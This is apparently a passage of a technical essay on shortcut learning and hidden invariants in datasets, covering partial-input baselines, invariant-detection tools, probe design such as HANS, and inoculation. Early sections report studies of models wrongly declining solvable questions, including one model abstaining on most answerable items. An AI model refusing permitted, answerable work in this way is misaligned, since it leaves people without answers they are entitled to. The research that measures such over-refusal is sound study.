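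When the statement was usable, four models pointed out that the question was unanswerable 8 to 30 percentage points less often. For the question about Jones, one model said that the problem contained no financial information when given the Ohio statement, but calculated 14 × $3 = $42 when given the price. Accepting the price is reasonable if the person asking is entitled to set it, and Madiraju never told the models to rely only on the original problem. Accepting it would be a more serious mistake if it came from an unreliable document. None of the models had received the abstention training described above, so it's unknown whether it would help here.

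### Refusing solvable problems

A model that declined every question would score perfectly on problems with missing premises, so most of these studies also test solvable problems, often the same ones with the missing fact restored. They report how many of these the model solves or wrongly declines. Gu and colleagues also penalised wrongful refusals during training, but with Judge-Then-Solve the share of solvable problems that the DeepSeek model answered still fell from 100% to 92.4%.

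In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a reward of 1 for a correct answer, c for declining and 0 for an error, with c between 0 and 1. Under this scheme, answering earns more on average than declining whenever the chance of being right is above c. Standard training still sometimes produced models that declined every problem. A model that almost always declines rarely produces a correct answer, so training has almost no correct answers to reinforce.

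Their solution was to maximise a different quantity,

(1 − c) · log(probability of success) + c · log(1 − probability of error).

The first logarithm falls without limit as success becomes rare, so training continues to push the model to attempt solutions. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points.

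These figures imply that the model declined at least 73% of the problems, although all were solvable. Counting those as wrongful refusals would be misleading, because without this training the model got most of the problems wrong. A model can have a good reason to decline even when the question isn't missing anything. Li and Gu ran into the same difficulty with graduate-level science questions, where longer training on one example led to more refusals.

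The distinction also matters for current models. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. In a second version of each question, they replaced the correct answer with another wrong one. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 74.1% of the questions without a correct option, but also on 63.0% of those with one. Removing the correct answer raised Claude Fable 5.1's abstention rate from 36.1% to 46.9%, and ChatGPT 5.6 Terra's from 0% to 1.5%. The average increase across the eight models was only about 5 percentage points.

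Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the correct answer is among the options. But the models had to answer without seeing the research papers, so they may often not have known which option was right. The published rates imply that when a correct option was available, Astra chose it in about 92% of the cases where it answered. Terra answered every time and was right in about 52%. Astra therefore seems to have abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong, though it also got fewer right overall, about 34%.

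## How to find a hidden invariant

In most of the cases so far, researchers suspected a particular regularity and designed a test for it. Someone with a new dataset may not have a regularity in mind, and how they can search for one depends on what they have: the generator's code, only the data, the means to train new models, a finished model, or written rules that the answers satisfy.

### Reading the generator's code

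A search through the code has four steps:

1. Describe every input that the task covers.
2. List every random choice the code makes and the values it can draw. Whatever the code fixes instead of drawing is an invariant, like the position of the coin in CoinRun.
3. List every kind of example the code throws away, such as the functions that SymPy could not integrate in Lample and Charton's forward method.
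4. For small sizes, enumerate all possible inputs, cross off those the generator can produce, and look for what the rest have in common.

A computer can check all 1,048,576 strings of 20 brackets in seconds. If the generator leaves out strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, the fourth step finds 167,960 missing strings. Checking all strings of 40 brackets would take about a million times as long, so enumeration soon becomes impractical, although the study of database queries enumerated 537 million small pairs.

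Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, examined a self-driving benchmark that records 21 yes-or-no facts about each traffic scene but whose decision code takes only 20 of them as inputs. Xu checked all 2²⁰ combinations of the 20 facts and confirmed that the remaining one, "road clear", is true exactly when four others (car, person, rider and other obstacle) are all false.

A model could therefore check only for the four kinds of obstacle instead of recognising a clear road. That hardly matters here, because the two are equivalent. An invariant does harm only if the task includes inputs that break it, and you can't tell from the code whether the task does.

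Looking for impossible inputs also misses near-invariants. In Ye and colleagues' connectivity experiments, a search for impossible graphs would have found none, yet the transformers still learned to count neighbours. It therefore helps to also estimate how often each kind of input appears.

### Hiding part of the input

People wrote the examples in many datasets, so there is no generator code to read. One way to look for invariants in such data is to train a *partial-input baseline*, a model that gets only part of each example. If it does well, the rest of the example isn't always needed to get the answer. Asai and Choi trained a baseline of this kind on questions without their passages.

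The method became well known through natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed paid workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write a hypothesis for each of the three labels.

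Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a model on hypotheses without their premises. It got 69.0% of SNLI's test labels right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. It also beat that baseline on five of the nine other datasets they tried, and on one of these it beat the best published result for models given both the premise and the hypothesis.

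Part of the explanation is that some words appear mostly with one label. Poliak and colleagues measured this as

P(label | word) = (number of hypotheses with that word and label) / (number of hypotheses with that word).

A word for which this is close to 1 nearly gives away the answer.

Researchers now use similar tests for questions about images and video. The usual "blind" test asks an existing model the questions without the pictures. It doesn't reveal what a model could learn from regularities in the questions themselves. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set*", therefore recommend that designers train a text-only model on their own test questions before release:

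1. Split the test set into five parts.
2. Train the model on the questions and answers in four parts, without images.
3. Score it on the fifth part.
4. Repeat until every part has had its turn, then compare the result with the model's score before training.

The table shows the scores of Qwen2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The gains use unrounded scores.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
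|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and distance in videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| VideoMME (videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (knowledge-based questions with images) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The questions in the two benchmarks with large gains are built from templates. In VSI-Bench, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". Some CV-Bench questions are about which of two objects is closer. Books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 that mention them, and a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 that mention one.

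Training data from the same templates has the same regularities. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions from these templates, its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Most of the apparent progress in video understanding was therefore possible without the video.

MMMU shows why the comparison with the untrained model matters. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the images, but training on the other questions hardly helped Qwen2-7B. GPT-4o's success probably came from general knowledge rather than from a pattern in the test.

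*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) applies the idea to a collection of fake news by training a model on the metadata alone. It treats success on this test as a sign that "the benchmark, not the model, deserves scrutiny".

A low score is much weaker evidence than a high one. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed why by hiding SNLI's labels in pairs of code words. They put A, C or E in the premise and B, D or F in the hypothesis:

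| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | follows | neither | contradicts |
| **C in premise** | contradicts | follows | neither |
| **E in premise** | neither | contradicts | follows |

Every row and column contains each label once, so neither code word alone gives any information about the label. A model that reads both code words can get every label right from the table without understanding either sentence.

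Real data has weaker patterns of this kind. Feng and colleagues trained a model on SNLI's hypotheses and got 70.1% accuracy. Adding just the last noun of each premise raised this to 74.6%, which solved about 15% of the examples the first model had got wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". People in photo captions tend to smile at cameras, so the right label was "contradicts".

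A high score proves that a cue exists, but not that models given the whole input use it, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out. To find out whether they do, researchers have to alter the cue and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) discusses such tests for language inference.

### Rules with no exceptions

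Partial-input baselines can reveal that a pattern exists without describing it. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) presents a software engineering tool that describes patterns explicitly. Daikon monitors a running program and reports properties that held every time. It can also read spreadsheets, so it can search a dataset with one example per row.

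Daikon checks 75 types of property, such as "x is constant", "x is at most y", "y = ax + b" and "this list is sorted". It discards any property that an observation contradicts, that follows from other properties it has found, or that could easily be a coincidence. Suppose a column contains random digits from 0 to 9. The chance that 0 never appears is 59% in five rows but only 0.003% in 100 rows, so its absence is worth reporting only in the 100-row case.

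Ernst and colleagues give the example of a program for a stack, a list where items are added and removed at one end. Daikon reported that the stack never contained an empty value. The program would have accepted one, but no test had used one. Similarly, a report that x is always above 0 may only mean that nobody tested zero or a negative number. Such a report also shows which test to add.

Most of the properties Daikon reports describe the program and not just its tests. In experiments with Java programs, a separate verification tool could prove more than 95% of them. A dataset usually has no program to check against, so a person has to decide which of the listed properties the task requires.

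Daikon can only find properties of the types it knows. Molina, Degiovanni and colleagues note in *Training Binary Classifiers as Data Structure Invariants* that it can't handle complex structural properties, such as whether a chain of links ever loops back on itself. It would probably have the same difficulty with proper nesting of brackets. Daikon could report that equal bracket counts imply a balanced string if someone added a column for each property, but anyone who thought to do that would already suspect the invariant.

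### Combinations of columns that barely vary

A program can search numerical data for some relations that nobody has thought of. In *Conformance Constraint Discovery*, Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues (2020) look for weighted sums of columns that stay almost constant across the training data. Their main example uses flight records. The last column below is arrival time minus departure time minus duration, in minutes.

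| Departure | Arrival | Duration | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:30 | 18:20 | 230 | 0 |
| 09:05 | 12:15 | 195 | −5 |
| 10:20 | 12:20 | 115 | 5 |
| 11:10 | 13:05 | 117 | −2 |
| 22:30 | 06:10 | 458 | −1,438 |

The difference is zero for the four daytime flights, apart from small errors in the records. The last flight lands the next morning, but the data doesn't include the arrival date, so the difference is off by the 1,440 minutes in a day.

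Suppose a model trains only on the daytime flights and needs the arrival time to predict delays. It can use the recorded arrival time, or it can add the duration to the departure time. For the first flight, both methods give minute 1,100 of the day. For the overnight flight, the recorded time is minute 370 and the sum is minute 1,808, so the model's prediction can be very different depending on which method it uses.

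Fariha and colleagues call such an input *unsafe*. Let C be the set of functions that a model might learn. An input t is unsafe if C contains two functions f and g such that

f(x) = g(x) = the correct output for every training input x, but f(t) ≠ g(t).

This definition expresses the tie between a shortcut and the intended solution as a property of a single new input. It is useful only if C is limited. If C contained every possible function, every input outside the training data would be unsafe, because two functions could differ on that input and agree everywhere else.

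A constraint that flags exactly the unsafe inputs always exists, but constructing it would mean comparing every pair of functions in C that fit the data. The weighted sums are a practical substitute. Fariha and colleagues find them with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data varies. They give the most weight to the directions with the least variation, which analysts normally discard, because if a weighted sum hardly changes in training, a model can rely on it without being penalised.

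They set the allowed range for each combination at four standard deviations either side of its average. A new input's violation is then

1 − e^(−d/σ),

where d is how far the input lies outside the range and σ is the combination's standard deviation in the training data. For the four daytime flights, σ is about 3.6. With an allowed range of −5 to 5, a difference of 8 gives a violation of about 0.57, and the overnight flight's violation is practically 1.

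In a test on real flight records, a linear model trained on daytime flights had an average error of 18.9 on new daytime flights and 80.5 on overnight ones. The average violation rose from 0.02% on the daytime flights to 27.68% on the overnight ones. The method gave this warning without using the model, its predictions or the true delays. It also didn't flag long daytime flights merely for being unusual.

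The combinations can be hard to interpret. On the full flight data, the method found

0.7 · arrival − 0.7 · departure − 0.14 · duration − 0.07 · distance ≈ 0,

which mixes the relation in the table with another one, that planes take about 0.12 minutes per mile. It can also raise false alarms if the model ignores the relation. Its main blind spot is that weighted sums capture only linear relations, although Fariha and colleagues say that it can be extended to others. In any case, it needs columns of numbers, so someone working with sentences or photographs would first have to decide what to measure.

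### Training models that disagree

With enough computing power, one can search for unsafe inputs by training several models that fit the data equally well and looking for inputs on which they give different answers. A person then decides which answers are right. The regret-seeking adversaries in the maze games also searched for revealing inputs, but they compared the agent's score with the best possible score.

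Training the same network several times from different starting weights may not be enough to reveal a shortcut. Of the 270 bracket models, 66 accepted every string of the missing kind. Two models chosen at random would both be in this group about 6% of the time, and comparing them would not reveal the shortcut. If training favored one shortcut more strongly, almost any pair would agree.

*Predicting is not Understanding* therefore forces the models to differ. It trains them together and penalises pairs that respond to the same features. For each model, it calculates how much the output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. This gives two lists of numbers, u and v, for each pair of models, and the penalty is

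(u · v)² / ((u · u)(v · v)),

where u · v means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In the pictures that joined a digit to a vehicle, two models that both used only the digit in the same way would get the maximum penalty of 1. If one used only the digit and the other only the vehicle, the penalty would be 0.

Models can satisfy this penalty by responding to different isolated pixels that don't matter in any natural picture, so a second penalty keeps them sensitive only to changes that occur in realistic images. The method learns these changes from a broad collection of unlabelled images.

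On a dataset of questions about photographs, this produced three models that gave the same answers to most training and validation questions but relied on different parts of the photographs. The paper criticises two similar methods for training only two models each, because its own test pictures contain four features that each predict the label.

Disagreement among the models shows that more than one rule fits the data, but not which rule is intended. Since all the models do equally well on held-out data, choosing between them requires test data from another source or someone who understands the task. Agreement is even less informative, because the models may share a shortcut despite the penalty, or the inputs used for comparison may all obey the invariant.

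### Reading a trained model

Studying a trained model can reveal an invariant that nobody noticed in the data. For example, in an informal experiment, toy transformers with one or two layers and at most about 10,000 weights learned to predict the next letter in sequences made of a random six-letter block repeated four times, such as ABCDEFABCDEFABCDEFABCDEF. After the first block, a model can predict every letter by copying from an earlier block.

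The experimenter examined the models' direct path, which turns the current letter into predictions without looking at any other letter. A matrix describes how this path raises or lowers the score of each possible next letter. Its tendency to copy is

(λ₁ + … + λₙ) / (|λ₁| + … + |λₙ|),

where λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of the matrix. The result is close to 1 if letters tend to raise their own chance of coming next and close to −1 if they tend to lower it. It was very close to −1 in every model, so the models had learned that a letter rarely follows itself.

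This is a near-invariant of the data because, with 26 letters, a random letter matches the one before it only about 4% of the time. The experimenter predicted that the models would do badly on blocks such as AABBCC, and they did. The loss rose from 1.40 to 2.31 in a two-layer model, and from 1.24 to 2.31 in a one-layer model modified to make copying easier. The generator can produce such blocks, but it does so about once in 17,576 tries, so the failure would barely affect the results of an ordinary held-out test.

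The training data also had an exact invariant, since every block in a sequence was the same. Copying from the first block therefore worked as well as copying from the latest one. From the models' weights and attention patterns, the experimenter concluded that the two-layer model looked for the first copy of a letter and the one-layer model mostly for the most recent. Sequences that began with two different blocks separated them:

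| Continuation | Loss of one-layer model | Loss of two-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the first block | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Repeats the second block | 0.73 | 6.42 |

A loss of 6.42 corresponds to a probability of about 0.2% per letter, far below the 4% from guessing at random. The models' similar losses on ordinary test sequences did not reveal this difference. The task does not define a correct continuation after two different blocks, so the sequence shows which rule each model learned but not that either rule is wrong.

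Nobody can read a large network this completely, so researchers usually test it for particular features, which can produce false alarms. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added the image of a microscope lens to some pictures in a skin-cancer dataset. A network trained on these pictures learned to treat the lens as a sign of melanoma. But the early layers of a network trained without this shortcut also responded to the lens, only because it was in the test pictures. Common methods therefore flagged features that a model had never learned to use, while the paper's method gave them almost no importance.

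### Asking the model for its rule

Language models can state a rule in words. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked models for both a rule and an answer on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. With so few examples, many rules can fit them.

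When the models received the colours as numbers from 0 to 9, OpenAI's o3 produced 77.1% of the grids correctly, compared with 73.0% for people who saw pictures. Beger and colleagues then sorted the rules by hand, according to whether they expressed the intended idea, fitted the examples in an unintended way, or didn't fit the examples. The best models' rules expressed the intended idea considerably less often than people's.

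In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the colours that appear least often, sort them by their code numbers and take the second smallest. This rule gave the correct grid. The code numbers were arbitrary labels, but their order happened to fit every example in the puzzle. In a made-up row coded 3, 5, 7, for instance, both rules give 5. If the row is 3, 7, 5, the intended answer is 7, but Claude's rule still gives 5.

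The comparison with people is imperfect because the human rules came only from puzzles that people had solved. The models also date from 2025, so the proportions may be out of date.

When the models saw pictures instead of numbers, they got fewer than 7% of the grids right without programming tools, but a substantial share of their rules still expressed the intended idea. They often couldn't read the grid accurately enough to apply the rule. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability when they saw numbers and understated it when they saw pictures.

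The rule a model states might not be the one that produced its answer. Beger and colleagues found that rules and grids matched in more than 90% of the cases they checked, which makes the rules reasonable evidence. But two rules that give the same grid would both match it, so this check can't show whether a model used one and reported the other.

### Counting the other solutions

In a *neurosymbolic* system, a neural network recognises concepts, such as the digits in two pictures, and fixed, explicit rules combine them, for example by adding the digits. If training checks only the final answer, the network can learn the wrong concepts and still produce the right answer every time. This is called a *reasoning shortcut*.

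The smallest example uses XOR, a rule that gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose a network reads both bits the wrong way round:

| True bits | XOR | Bits as the network reads them | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The answers are identical on all four inputs, so this failure would go undetected even with a complete dataset. The error appears only when another task uses the same bits. For instance, a rule that gives 1 only if both bits are 1 would give the wrong answer for 1, 1.

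Because the rules are explicit, a program can count the alternatives. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, use a task with pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums fix the meanings of 0 and 1, but three readings of the other digits satisfy the rest:

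| Picture of 2 | Picture of 3 | Picture of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |

Only the first row is intended. Requiring different digits to have different readings would remove the other two, since the second row uses 3 twice and the third reads both 1 and 3 as 1.

That requirement isn't always enough. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an example with four pictures that show 0, 1, 2 and 3. The first and last must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. The first picture can have any of the four values, which determines the last. The two remaining values can go to the middle pictures in either order, so 4 × 2 = 8 readings satisfy the rules. Labelling the first two pictures would leave only the intended reading.

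For small sets of rules, a logic solver can list every alternative in this way. Takemura and colleagues proved that it is coNP-complete, in general, to decide whether the intended reading is the only one. A single alternative is enough to show that it isn't, and a program can check that alternative quickly, but confirming that the intended reading is the only one means ruling out every alternative. "Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in coNP, so a fast method that always worked would imply P = NP. Many practical cases may still be easy.

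Counting the alternatives also doesn't predict which ones a network will learn. Xu trained models on arithmetic with pictures of digits and found 94 cases in which a model misread the digits but still got the right answer. In all of them the answer was a product equal to zero, a case the theory had singled out in advance. If one digit is 0, the other can be anything without changing the product. Another 12 answers allowed alternative readings, but none produced a shortcut.

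Most of the product-of-zero cases could be ordinary mistakes that happened not to affect the answer, rather than the result of a learned rule. There were 9.4 per training run, and independent misreadings at the models' usual error rates would have produced about 6.2.

A network can also satisfy a rule by never meeting its condition. In another of Takemura and Inoue's tasks, the training data has no labelled 6s. Instead, the network is given a rule that if a picture looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. The network can obey this rule by never recognising an upside-down picture as a 9, but then it never learns from the rule what a 6 looks like.

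Counting the readings that the rules allow works only if someone has written down the concepts and rules. Even if the rules allow only one reading, the network might recognise a digit by a mark in the corner of the picture, and the count would not reveal this.

### Why no search can certify a dataset

Suppose a dataset leaves out an input t that the task covers. A function that matches the intended solution everywhere except at t still fits every training example. It relies on the invariant "the input is not t". So, strictly speaking, every incomplete dataset has an invariant that some shortcut could exploit.

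Most of these shortcuts are too contrived for a network to learn. A useful certificate would have to cover only the plausible ones, but which ones those are depends on the network and its training as well as the data, as the bracket models showed.

Checking a fixed list of suspected shortcuts isn't enough, because the list may be incomplete. Feng and colleagues argue that nobody can list every shortcut a model could use. If people could write down every test a model needs to pass, they would already have rules that solve the task.

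The data also doesn't contain the designers' intentions. The coin's fixed position in CoinRun is harmful if they want the agent to get the coin, but not if they want it to reach the end of the level. Even with a perfect list of invariants, someone would need to judge which ones are harmful.

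## How to build and read a probe that breaks the invariant

Once a search has turned up a suspicious invariant, the next step is to test whether a trained model relies on it. Breaking the invariant is usually the easy part. It is harder to build inputs that a model would fail for only one reason, and four rules help with this:

1. The correct answer must stay well defined. If it doesn't, a "failure" may only be a disagreement about what the question means, as with many of the irrelevant clauses in GSM-NoOp.
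2. The shortcut must give a specific answer that differs from the correct one. Any wrong answer shows that something went wrong, but a wrong answer that someone predicted in advance points to the cause.
3. Nothing but the invariant should change. If a probe is also longer than the training examples or uses rarer words, either difference could explain a failure.
4. Each probe needs a control, an input that is just as unusual but on which the shortcut still gives the correct answer. The filler clauses without digits did this job for word problems.

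### An example with parcels

Suppose a company trains a model to read a delivery log and name the parcel with the latest arrival time. Each time a parcel arrived, the software that wrote the training logs added a line and gave the parcel the next number, so the latest parcel is always on the last line and always has the highest number. Because of these two invariants, a model could get every training answer right by comparing the times, copying the last line or picking the highest number.

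Each probe is an ordinary log with something swapped between its last two lines. The control has the same kind of swap between its first two lines.

| Change | Log, from top to bottom | Latest time (intended) | Last line | Highest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 at 09:15, 2 at 11:40, 3 at 14:05 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Control: swap first two lines | 2 at 11:40, 1 at 09:15, 3 at 14:05 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
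| Swap last two lines | 1 at 09:15, 3 at 14:05, 2 at 11:40 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Swap last two numbers | 1 at 09:15, 3 at 11:40, 2 at 14:05 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Swap last two times | 1 at 09:15, 2 at 14:05, 3 at 11:40 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

No single probe is enough. A model that picks the highest number passes the first probe, and a model that copies the last line passes the second. The third probe also catches a model that passes the first two by copying the last line when that line has the highest number and comparing the times otherwise.

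The control puts the times out of order just as much as the first probe, but it leaves the latest parcel at the bottom. If a model gets the control right and answers "2" to the first probe, it is probably copying the last line. If it fails both, the disorder itself may be causing the errors. The number and time swaps need their own controls, made the same way.

"Which parcel is last?" becomes ambiguous once the lines are reordered, so the question should ask for the latest arrival time. All the times should be different and fall on the same day.

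A real probe set would need longer logs, with the latest arrival in many different positions. Otherwise the set would have an invariant of its own, since the answer would always be on one of the last two lines. Longer logs also make it easier to recognise guessing. Suppose that, on logs of six parcels with the lines rearranged, a model names the parcel on the last line 70% of the time, the correct parcel 22% and the other four parcels 8% in total. If those 8% are guesses, and the model guesses each of the six parcels equally often, then about 2% of its answers are guesses that land on the last line, and the other 68% come from copying that line.

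### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, followed most of these rules when they built HANS, a probe set for natural language inference. They suspected that models answer "follows" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. This shortcut gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one when the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words in a different order.

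The word-overlap rule is a near-invariant of MNLI, a standard training set with 392,702 sentence pairs. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. Even these exceptions may not prevent a model from learning the rule, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those pairs with a second shortcut about negation and still use the word-overlap rule elsewhere.

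HANS has 30 templates with 1,000 sentence pairs each, and the hypothesis follows in half of them. There are three groups:

- The hypothesis rearranges words from the premise, as in the example about the judge.
- It is an unbroken stretch of the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced", but the doctor did the dancing.
- It is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains "the artist slept" but doesn't imply it.

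To keep the sentences familiar, McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that appear in MNLI at least 50 times in each grammatical pattern the templates needed. They also chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination. Otherwise a model could have rejected a hypothesis such as "The book read the student" without looking at the premise.

They tested four models trained on MNLI. The last three columns give accuracy on pairs where the hypothesis does not follow.

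| Model | MNLI test | Rearranged words | Unbroken stretch | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA, which ignores word order | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM, which reads words in sequence | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN, which receives a grammatical analysis | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT, a pretrained transformer | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

When the hypothesis did follow, all four models were right at least 93% of the time. A model that chose between the two answers at random would have scored about 50% on both halves. Scores near zero on one half are much better evidence of a shortcut, because they mean the models almost always made the predicted mistake.

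The sentences were also hard for people, but people were almost as accurate when the hypothesis followed as when it didn't. Ninety-five online workers averaged 76%, with 75% when it followed and 77% when it didn't. Three linguists averaged 97%.

HANS lacks a control for models that answer "follows" to any short, simple pair of sentences. The word-overlap rule also gives "follows" for all 30,000 pairs, so the set can't distinguish the rule from that habit. A pair such as "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The lawyer paid the judge" would separate them, because the word "lawyer" is missing from the premise. BERT's results give some evidence against the habit, since BERT was right about half the time on clauses introduced by words such as "if" and "unless", though it was never right when the subject and object changed places.

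### Later scores on HANS

BERT still fails with the usual training. In *UNMASK* (2026), it scored about 10%, 1% and 5% on the three groups where the hypothesis doesn't follow. The best remedy that preserved accuracy on the half where it does follow raised these scores to 55%, 19% and 35%.

Large language models do much better. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI with no solved examples in its prompt, while BERT scored 52% and 84%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may score higher.

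The same study shows how a probe score can rise for the wrong reason. When Min and colleagues added a formal notation for each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's HANS score rose to 87%, but its MNLI score fell to 75%. The notation exaggerated small differences in wording, which made the model answer "does not follow" more often. Those extra answers raise the score on the half of HANS where older models failed, so the two halves need separate scores.

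### Shortcut or unfamiliar input?

Unusual inputs can also push a model towards one answer. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports that when the nouns were deleted from MNLI sentences, GPT-4o's most frequent answer rose from 38% of its responses to 65%. Correcting for this drift reduced the loss of accuracy from 28.2 to 20.9 percentage points. If the shortcut predicts the answer the model drifts towards, the drift can look like use of the shortcut.

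A study of Sudoku raises the same question in a harder form. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, examined the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network that passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly:

next state = F(current state, puzzle).

A completed grid can be read from the state after each pass. The designers assumed the state would stop changing once the grid was correct. The model trained on variants of 1,000 extremely hard puzzles and solved 55.0% of new, equally hard ones. Whenever it found the solution to one of these new puzzles, it kept that solution.

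Ren and Liu then made very easy puzzles by emptying one row, or just one cell, of a finished grid. The model stayed stable on such puzzles only about 75% of the time. It often found the right grid in the first few passes and then changed it. In rarer cases, it never solved a puzzle with a single empty cell. Its design lets it overwrite the puzzle's given digits.

Every training puzzle was extremely hard, which is an exact invariant, and the model failed when Ren and Liu broke it with easy puzzles. But this invariant doesn't allow any obvious shortcut. Knowing that a puzzle is hard doesn't reveal any of its digits, and Ren and Liu don't identify a rule that would both solve hard puzzles and predict the model's particular mistakes on easy ones.

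Their explanation is that the model had too little practice with nearly finished grids. Training adjusted each pass separately, always toward the full solution of a very hard puzzle. The model got easier problems only when one of its own passes produced a partial solution, which became common only late in training.

Ren and Liu provided this practice by adding a simplified copy of each training puzzle, with randomly chosen empty cells filled in. The failures on easy puzzles disappeared, and accuracy on the hard ones rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. This gain also suggests that the model had been missing a skill rather than using a shortcut. A shortcut that fits an exact invariant does as well on held-out puzzles as the intended solution, so replacing it should not raise the held-out score.

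It is less clear which skill produced the gain. The original model already kept its correct solutions to hard puzzles, so greater stability can't be the whole explanation. The model may have learned from the copies how to finish partly solved grids, or the extra variety may have helped in some other way. Adding the same number of hard puzzles instead of the copies would help separate these possibilities.

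The model's failure on the easy puzzles therefore seems better explained by a skill that was never trained than by an exploited regularity. Either way, it reveals little about how the model solves the hard ones.

Relabelling the digits is a more informative test. Swapping every 3 with every 7, for example, leaves a puzzle's logic and difficulty unchanged, and the training data already included such changes. A solver that applied the rules consistently would solve all the relabelled versions or none. When Ren and Liu made nine relabelled versions of each puzzle and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 55.0% to 73.2%. The model's success on a puzzle therefore depended partly on arbitrary labels, which is one reason they describe the model as guessing.

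### Inoculation

Ren and Liu's remedy resembles a general method for diagnosing failures from *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019). The method takes a model that does well on its original test but badly on a probe set, fine-tunes it on a small number of probes, then scores it again on the original test and on probes it hasn't trained on.

| Result after inoculation | Likely explanation |
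|---|---|
| The probe score recovers and the original score holds | The original data lacked examples of this kind |
| Neither score changes much | The model has difficulty learning this kind of input |
| The original score falls | The two datasets conflict, or the probes have a regularity of their own |

Liu and colleagues tried this on several probe sets for language inference. One set added "and true is true" to every hypothesis, which introduces words that the premise lacks without changing whether the hypothesis follows from it. Another added "and false is not true", because models tend to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. On both sets, fine-tuning on 100 examples was enough for ESIM to recover more than 90% of the lost accuracy while staying accurate on the original test. These failures therefore came from gaps in the training data that a few examples could fill.

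The second result occurred with misspelled words, where further training hardly helped even a version of ESIM that could read individual letters. This suggests a limit of the model, although a different training method or many more examples might still have worked.

The third result came from a set about comparing quantities, where ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples but scored lower on the original test. A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 sentence pairs, and Liu and colleagues found that it didn't need to. In 35% of the examples, the hypothesis contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the same label. Three simple rules were enough to score over 80%.

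Something similar probably happened with a version of SQuAD that added a distracting sentence to the end of each passage. Training one model on 400 of these examples closed more than 60% of the gap, but the model could have just learned to ignore the last sentence. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), training on 100 to 300 altered examples also made a model better at altered questions about tables but worse on the original tests.

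HANS has the same weakness when it becomes training material. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs from the HANS templates to MNLI, and BERT then scored 100% on new pairs from those templates. They also trained versions with some templates left out. BERT handled several of the missing ones well, but passive sentences gave a striking result:

| Passive pairs in the added training data | Passive pairs left out for testing | BERT's accuracy on those left out |
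|---|---|---|
| Only ones where the hypothesis follows | Ones where it doesn't | 0% |
| Only ones where the hypothesis doesn't follow | Ones where it does | 0% |

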